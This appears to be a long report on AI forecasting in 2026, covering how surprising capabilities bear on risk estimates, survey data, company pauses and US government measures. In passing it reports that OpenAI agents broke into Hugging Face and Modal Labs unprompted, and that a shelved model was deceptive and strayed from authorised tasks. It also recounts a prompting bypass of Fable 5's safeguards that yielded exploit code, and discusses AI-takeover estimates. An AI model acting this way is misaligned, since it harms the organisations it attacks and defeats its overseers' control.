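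Google's progress is another reason for doubt. Its public models had been well behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI six months earlier, but they caught up in the autumn. If each company's progress depended mainly on how good its internal AI was, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. Tadepalli accepts that Google may still be behind on unreleased models, but says Google's own results on automated research look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. METR's finding may therefore describe an unusual company or year, and forecasts for the whole industry should allow for that.

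The feedback loop could also weaken. In Cotra's formula, a laboratory with a fixed supply of computing power for experiments needs four times as much research labour to double its rate of algorithmic progress, and 16 times as much to quadruple it. Even that may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes that more labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. If testing an idea takes a two-week training run, a researcher who prepares it in an hour instead of a day still waits two weeks for the result. A laboratory could get around this by choosing its experiments better, so that it needs fewer of them.

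Data could be another limit. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and in August Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would make timelines a little longer. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This matters because METR had seen internal forecasts and plans that outsiders had not, but the details are redacted. METR also said that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers had described only early signs that this might come soon.

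Mowshowitz changed his forecast only slightly, for a different reason. He had already expected something like METR's finding, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their work. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's assessment. In Mowshowitz's view, people who made large revisions in November were correcting an earlier failure to take the companies seriously. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. A forecaster who barely changed their forecast in November may therefore have expected slow progress all along or have already expected fast progress. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did revise his dates and now expects superintelligence by 2030.

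The forecast for all white-collar work also depends on a step that METR did not examine. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that outperforms experts in nearly every other field. Tadepalli points out that many people with long timelines dispute this. A superhuman AI researcher could run thousands of experiments on training methods, but to learn how to negotiate a merger or manage a hospital, it might need data that exists only inside law firms and hospitals. Useful feedback there can take months or years. METR's evidence concerns progress towards automating AI research, so it gives no reason for less doubt to someone who already expected that automation soon but doubted that the resulting AI would master other professions.

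## Whether a surprising capability means greater danger

Shorter timelines do not by themselves make AI more dangerous. For example, a model harms nobody by proving a famous theorem 28 years early. An ability causes serious harm only if someone uses it to do serious damage, or an AI system misuses it that way unprompted, and the defences fail. The surprises of 2026 are strong evidence that certain abilities exist, but most of them are much weaker evidence about whether those abilities will lead to serious harm.

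### From ability to harm

The chance that a particular ability leads to serious harm is a product of four probabilities:

chance of harm = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(defences fail, if misuse occurs) × P(serious harm, if they fail)

When a model demonstrates the ability, the first probability becomes 1. If nothing else changes, a forecaster who had thought the ability 5% likely by then must multiply the whole estimate by 20, while one who had thought it 80% likely multiplies by only 1.25. If they agree on the other three probabilities, they now have the same estimate of the danger.

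The mathematical results are of almost no use to an attacker, so they matter for safety mainly as hints about what models will do later. Skill at building exploits is useful to an attacker, but the attacker still needs access to the model and a reason to attack. The break-in at Hugging Face is also evidence about misuse and defences, because OpenAI's agents attacked unprompted and succeeded. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents also broke into a second company, Modal Labs.

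A capability that arrives earlier than expected affects defences mostly by leaving defenders less time to prepare. The same capability can also help defenders, as when Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to repair their software.

Experts think precautions would greatly reduce the risks from AI. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them about 24 such risks. They judged 18 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With pragmatic precautions, the number fell to five, one of which was weapons and cyberattacks. A loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe even if nobody died, so these are not forecasts of extinction.

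Faster AI progress may also add less to some harms than people assume. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and in May and June 2026 the LEAP panel forecast how much they would report in 2031. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecast as $70 billion if AI progress is rapid and $46 billion if it is slow. By these forecasts, about half of the increase expected with rapid progress would also happen with slow progress.

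### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI progress is fast and a 70% chance that it is slow. A model then does something that had a 50% chance of happening by that date if progress was fast and a 7% chance if it was slow. Bayes' rule gives the forecaster's new belief in fast progress:

P(fast, given the result) = (0.30 × 0.50) / (0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.07) = 0.150 / 0.199 ≈ 75%

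The forecaster also thinks that a catastrophe is 20% likely if progress is fast and 2% likely if it is slow. The total risk more than doubles:

before: 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 2% = 7.4%

after: 0.754 × 20% + 0.246 × 2% ≈ 15.6%

A second forecaster agrees with all of this but puts the danger at 7.4% however fast AI progresses. They should also raise their probability of fast progress to 75%, but their estimate of the risk should stay at 7.4%. A third might think slow progress is more dangerous, perhaps because it gives more countries time to build powerful systems. That forecaster should become less worried.

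The result cannot show which of the three is right about the danger. A good record of predicting the pace of AI does not show this either, because accuracy on short-run questions in the 2022 tournament was not associated with any one view of existential risk.

The first forecaster's new estimate also depends on how likely the result was under the slow-progress view. If that probability had been 25% instead of 7%, belief in fast progress would rise only to 46% and the total risk to 10.3%. Double counting is an equally serious problem. Suppose a second, equally surprising result comes from the same improvement in training and so adds almost no new information. A forecaster who treats it as independent evidence will become 96% sure of fast progress and put the risk at about 19%.

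LEAP's experts estimated the risk, under both slow and rapid AI progress, of a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
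|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If the figures for 2100 replace the invented 2% and 20%, the same surprise would raise the total risk from 4.4% to about 8%. The median expert is therefore in roughly the same position as the first forecaster and should take a surprise as a sign of greater danger, though the increase is smaller.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel both wrote that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before so many people could die. The gap between the columns may reflect more than speed, because a world with rapid AI progress might also have weaker regulation.

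### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology offers the best test so far of whether people can use a model's abilities. By 2025, frontier models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and researchers feared that the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether LLMs help novices in a real laboratory.

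The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

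Four people with AI (5.2% of that group) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group learned to keep cells alive and growing, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

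Participants struggled partly because the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The outcome was a surprise in the opposite direction from the benchmark results. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would succeed, which badly underestimated how hard the work was. They may still have been right about how much AI helps, because their forecasts imply that AI makes success 2.25 times as likely, which is within the interval from the pooled results.

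With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had also simplified some tasks and did not require participants to buy materials or set up a laboratory, so even the nine who succeeded had not shown that they could complete a real project. Trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer, might benefit much more than novices. The models are now well over a year old, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for frontier AI.

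Anthropic has since rated its own models as more dangerous than the trial might suggest. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, it treated that model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds, for help with known types of chemical or biological weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

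These ratings are consistent with the trial because they concern much newer models, and a company that uses a threshold to decide on safeguards has good reason to act before anyone proves that a novice could succeed. Repeating the trial with late-2026 models would provide better evidence than either the ratings or the original trial.

### Changed estimates and newly voiced ones

In September 2026 several researchers at leading AI companies published alarming estimates within days of each other. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of training research there and at OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces Coxon's statement that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many senior researchers choose milder words for the press. Some of the alarm predated the year's surprises. In 2023, according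 to AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), hundreds of scientists and industry figures, including the heads of the top American laboratories, signed a statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war.

Responding to Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI "could kill all humans", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), quoting the BBC, adds that he meant within the next decade and that he was worried by how quickly AI was advancing. The news site Common Dreams reported that he considered the risk from current models low, so his estimate is about systems that do not exist yet. The speed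 of progress is part of his reasoning, but that does not show that his estimate had gone up.

The evidence that Paul Christiano changed his mind is better. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Christiano "now sees" a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. By November he put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10%. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year implies that a takeover would follow in about 30% of cases. If he had thought superintelligence half as likely, the same 30% would have given a takeover risk of 5%. A near-term risk estimate can therefore double because someone expects superintelligence sooner, even if their view of how controllable AI will be has not changed.

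At a series of lectures in Toronto that month, Geoffrey Hinton said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control, according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The claim about timing is a revised forecast, but he has voiced the worry about control publicly since 2023.

Other researchers gave figures that are not comparable, although they appear to be. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites two of the highest, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

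| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Irving | Human extinction | Not specified | About 50% |
| Williams | Human extinction, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown | Three years | 70% |
| Median LEAP expert | AI kills more than 10% of people, if progress is rapid | By 2050 | 5% |

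Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while Williams' 70% over three years is about 33% a year. Williams' figure is seven times Hubinger's minimum but implies a yearly risk more than 30 times as high. Williams' figure also assumes no regulation or slowdown, so his overall estimate could be much lower. The LEAP figure is the lowest in the table, although it covers a less extreme outcome over a longer period. It may be lower partly because researchers who think extinction very unlikely have little reason to announce a number, and newspapers have little reason to print one.

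Some people say directly that surprises changed their expectations. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI progress could outpace people's ability to understand or control it. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that she was surprised "again and again", however often she updated her predictions. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a survey of national security practitioners, many of whom had revised their predictions in the previous few months. The survey closed before the summer's loss-of-control incidents.

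Expecting more from AI does not always change how people behave. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes how academic researchers, once wary of bold predictions because the field had often overpromised, now struggle to name a task they are sure AI won't manage soon. Some expect AI to surpass people at every mental task before long, but they seem not to have changed how they live.

### Surveys of researchers and the public

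More than half of the AI researchers in a survey reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Researchers' policy preferences can change while their estimates of risk stay the same. A researcher who has always put the chance of disaster at 5% might begin to favour a slowdown because the dangerous period now seems closer.

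A survey can show that estimates of risk have risen only if it repeats an earlier question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a large survey led by Katja Grace, used almost the same questions as rounds in 2016 and 2022. Half of the 2023 respondents thought there was at least a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that this way of asking the question promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

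Researchers gave a different impression when asked an open-ended question. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, reports that a team there asked over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI and concluded that most were not preoccupied with an existential threat. The two surveys are compatible, because someone who thinks extinction is 5% likely may still worry more about a harm that seems nearly certain.

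Polls of the public have the same problem. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported an apparent rise of ten percentage points. With a sample of YouGov's size, sampling error alone would rarely produce so large a change, but different wording could. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), published the same day, says that about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten could reasonably call that a moderate risk without calling the outcome likely.

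Most Americans want more caution, regardless of how their fear of extinction has changed. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

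The public is less pessimistic than experts about some AI risks. In LEAP, the median member of the public gave a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 70% for the median superforecaster. Yet in LEAP's spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 70% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The superforecasters evidently thought AI could cause a serious disaster and still do more good than harm.

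### Company delays as evidence of perceived risk

Companies lose time and money when they delay a project, so a delay can be better evidence of what their leaders fear than anything they say. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused model training in parts of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Sam Altman, who had long argued for rapid progress, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The benchmark scores of the previous months had not prompted such a reaction.

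OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 28 September). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. The decision is therefore much stronger evidence of concern about how a model would use its abilities than of concern about the abilities themselves.

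The decision can also be seen as ordinary quality control, since few customers want an agent that deceives them. Some insiders doubted that OpenAI was very cautious. David Robinson, who led the writing of its safety reports, had left by early October and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the shelving delayed its next top model by only about a month.

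Anthropic's delay came earlier in development, before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its head, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while it improved security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision, so it looks more like a response to the general pace of progress than to any one surprise.

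Critics doubt that the pause will achieve much. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Twelve days before the announcement, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" for warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

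A short delay does not prove that a company's leaders see little danger. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by company employees, says that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A chief executive who thought the risk very high might still choose a delay of six weeks over six months, believing that a less careful rival would use the extra time to take the lead.

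## What the US government did after each surprise

In 2026 the US government intervened in the AI industry several times. It mostly treated AI as a security matter, relying on intelligence agencies, export controls, secrecy or early official access to models instead of ordinary product rules. Most of these interventions followed advances in AI hacking or codebreaking. Forecasts about the famous proofs were among the year's furthest off, but no federal measure is clearly linked to those proofs.

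The table lists the steps in order. The last column rates the evidence that something an AI model could do led officials to act.

| Date in 2026 | What came before | Measure | Legal force | Evidence that a capability caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Contract dispute over military use | Pentagon names Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Binds the military and its contractors | None |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | Executive order on early access to models | Binds agencies, voluntary for companies | Strong |
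| 12 June | Report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding, with penalties | Moderate |
| Late June | OpenAI shows officials GPT-5.6 | Request to limit the release | None | Moderate |
| 29 September | Hugging Face break-in, resignations and famous proofs | Accord with AI companies, and an order on terminology | Accord voluntary, order binds agencies | Weak |
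| 4 October | Accord, and private talks about encryption | Task force under the intelligence director | Unclear | Suggestive |
| By October | Companies' progress in codebreaking | Reported requests to pause research (unnamed sources) | Unclear | Strong, if the reports are right |
| 2 December | Weaknesses in encryption | Public warning from the NSA | Advice | Very strong |
| 3 December | September Accord | Deadlines for safety teams and auditors | Voluntary | Weak |

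### A dispute that began before the surprises

The year's first security measure against an AI company came from a dispute over who controlled how its models could be used. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk", which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work.

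Anthropic did not announce Mythos Preview until April, after the designation, so the model's hacking ability cannot explain it. According to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, the NSA was using Mythos Preview while its parent department, the Pentagon, was trying to block Anthropic as a supplier. The article relays an Axios report based on two unnamed sources.

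The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any company that can update its models has that ability, so the Pentagon could use the same argument against Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

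### The June executive order

On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an order on advanced AI models. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. He signed a similar version on 2 June. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) compares the two. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other trusted partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. Trump also gave the commerce secretary a role in the consultations.

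The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access 30 days before releasing a model to trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. News reports often mistakenly describe the 30 days as a period before public release. A developer that plans to give its partners a model on 1 October could give it to the government on 1 September, and the public might not get it until much later.

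Other parts of the order deal with defence. Trump gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. He also told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

The order binds federal agencies but requires nothing of AI companies, and it expressly rules out using the framework to create mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy website, argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed licensing unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026), published on the same site, called the framework promising but argued, contrary to the industry's complaint, that it should have been mandatory.

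The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives broad reasons for the order: stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and American leadership in AI. Neither it nor the order cites a particular model as the reason, but there is good evidence that Mythos Preview was the main cause. The law firm Lewis Brisbois says new frontier models prompted a marked change of course by an administration that had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says the company had worked with officials on the approach for ten weeks, so that work began around 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

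The content of the order also suggests that officials were reacting to Mythos Preview. The order's classified test covers only hacking, the ability that had led Anthropic to restrict the model. If officials had been reacting to AI progress in general, they would probably have included biological weapons or loss of control as well.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Government officials learned of the researchers' report, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

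*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, says that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. US export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

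This was the only step in the sequence that legally forced a developer to withdraw a model. Just Security had said that licensing would need a basis in existing law. Ten days after the June order, Lutnick cited existing laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The Amazon report almost certainly prompted the restrictions, but it did not reveal a new ability. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also says testers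 at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Officials may still have feared that a better bypass would give the public Mythos 5's full hacking ability. If so, they were reacting to what the model could do, even though the Amazon report showed very little of it. Cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself, writing that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its "product as a munition in every press release".

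Others suspected that officials wanted to punish the company. Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic" (R Street Institute, 2026, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight*). Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy under Trump, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or an extreme view of national security.

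The outcome fits both explanations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. That suggests officials had a specific goal, but also that his refusal had annoyed them. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (Axios, 2026) described this as a sign that a bitter four-month standoff was easing. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

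According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the Commerce Department based its decision on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that technology will reach people who should not have it. Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. DW reports that Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks. The company also promised to give officials earlier access to its models and safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Anthropic was now offering more than the government had asked of any developer in the June order.

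### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still unavailable. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported, citing one unnamed source, that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to government-approved partners. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release.

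The next day OpenAI confirmed the request, which had previously been attributed only to an unnamed source. It said it had shown officials the model's capabilities and, at their request, would start with a small group of trusted partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. DW links the request to models' skill at finding software flaws. Both reasons fit the June order, which asked officials to design a framework for early access by August. In effect, they were already arranging that access informally before the framework was due.

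No incident or published test result explains why GPT-5.6 in particular alarmed officials. Its most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, later failed every attempt at AISI's Zero Energy network, so it is not at all clear that the model was unusually dangerous. The request is better evidence that officials had become more worried since April than that the model's abilities had jumped.

The request had no legal force. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its situation voluntary, unlike the order Anthropic had to obey. But OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and had good reason to think that refusing might hurt the company. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, so the restriction lasted about 12 days. OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

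In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said the administration was choosing who could use new models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that it approved AI releases by private companies. Both accounts could be true if officials choose the first users but do not formally approve the release. The order only invited developers to choose those users together with the government.

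### The Accord, a new name for AI and the task force

On 29 September, AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, researchers had publicly warned of extinction, and AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Any of these events could have prompted the Accord, but the evidence does not show which, if any, did.

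Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the legal definition stayed the same. The new name can mislead because it also covers ordinary spam filters, which are nothing like what forecasters call "superintelligence". The NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page uses the new name for the agency's AI security work, which doesn't mean the agency thinks superintelligence has arrived.

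On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He chose Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, to lead it, which is clearer evidence than the Accord that the government is treating AI as a security matter. VandeHei infers that the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" influenced the choice, because he thinks no other federal agency has the skill and staff to test the best models and deal with an encryption crisis. The timing supports his inference, since he reports that officials and companies had been discussing encryption in private since the summer.

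### The reported pauses in codebreaking research

VandeHei's account of those private talks names no sources. He reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because some intelligence officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all three companies had agreed.

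*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. According to the report, Google had nearly stopped its work in November, and one of the sources said Anthropic had been waiting since October. The New York Times had already reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused at the agency's request.

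These reports broadly agree, but they may not be independent, because the news organisations may have spoken to the same people. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency disputed the accounts of a requested pause on 8 December. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such research should proceed and "who sees what when". His remark makes the agency's involvement more plausible but does not confirm a request to stop.

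Reuters' sources also said the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, limits on customers' ability to find weaknesses, and a requirement to show the agency important findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control many advanced encryption programs.

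The proposed rules could shut foreign researchers out of key research. American AI companies employ experts from many countries and would have to seek exemptions for them or limit key research to American staff. One source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts believe such controls would harm national security.

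Security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would do the research themselves. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", he told Reuters. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right and apply to codebreaking, the pause may have used up almost two-thirds of Anthropic's lead. This objection is weaker if Chinese developers would need to steal American methods to catch up, because a pause leaves them less to steal.

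VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them. He says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but does not name them or say what the agency found, so outsiders cannot judge whether the decisions were sensible.

### The public warning and the auditors

The NSA's encryption warning of 2 December has the best-documented cause of any measure in the sequence, because Anthropic, OpenAI and British officials all confirmed that a real discovery prompted it. VandeHei says the warning came sooner than even the companies expected and that the NSA then published specific guidelines, which all three companies welcomed.

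The warning was advisory, so companies did not have to change their encryption. Google and Mozilla still sped up their moves to stronger encryption, according to Reuters. They needed little persuading, because attackers could exploit a weakness in their products whether or not the law required them to fix it.

On 3 December the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they know the minimum standards companies must meet.

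This announcement came one day after the encryption warning, but the warning is unlikely to have caused the deadlines, which put the September Accord into practice. The commitments are still voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would break a promise to the president but not necessarily a law. Unlike the NSA's secret testing, audits would at least give people outside a company some way to check its controls.

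### What the president said

Trump's public statements did not closely match the agencies' actions. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). By then the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and the White House had asked OpenAI to limit a third. Two weeks after the remark, Trump signed the Accord.

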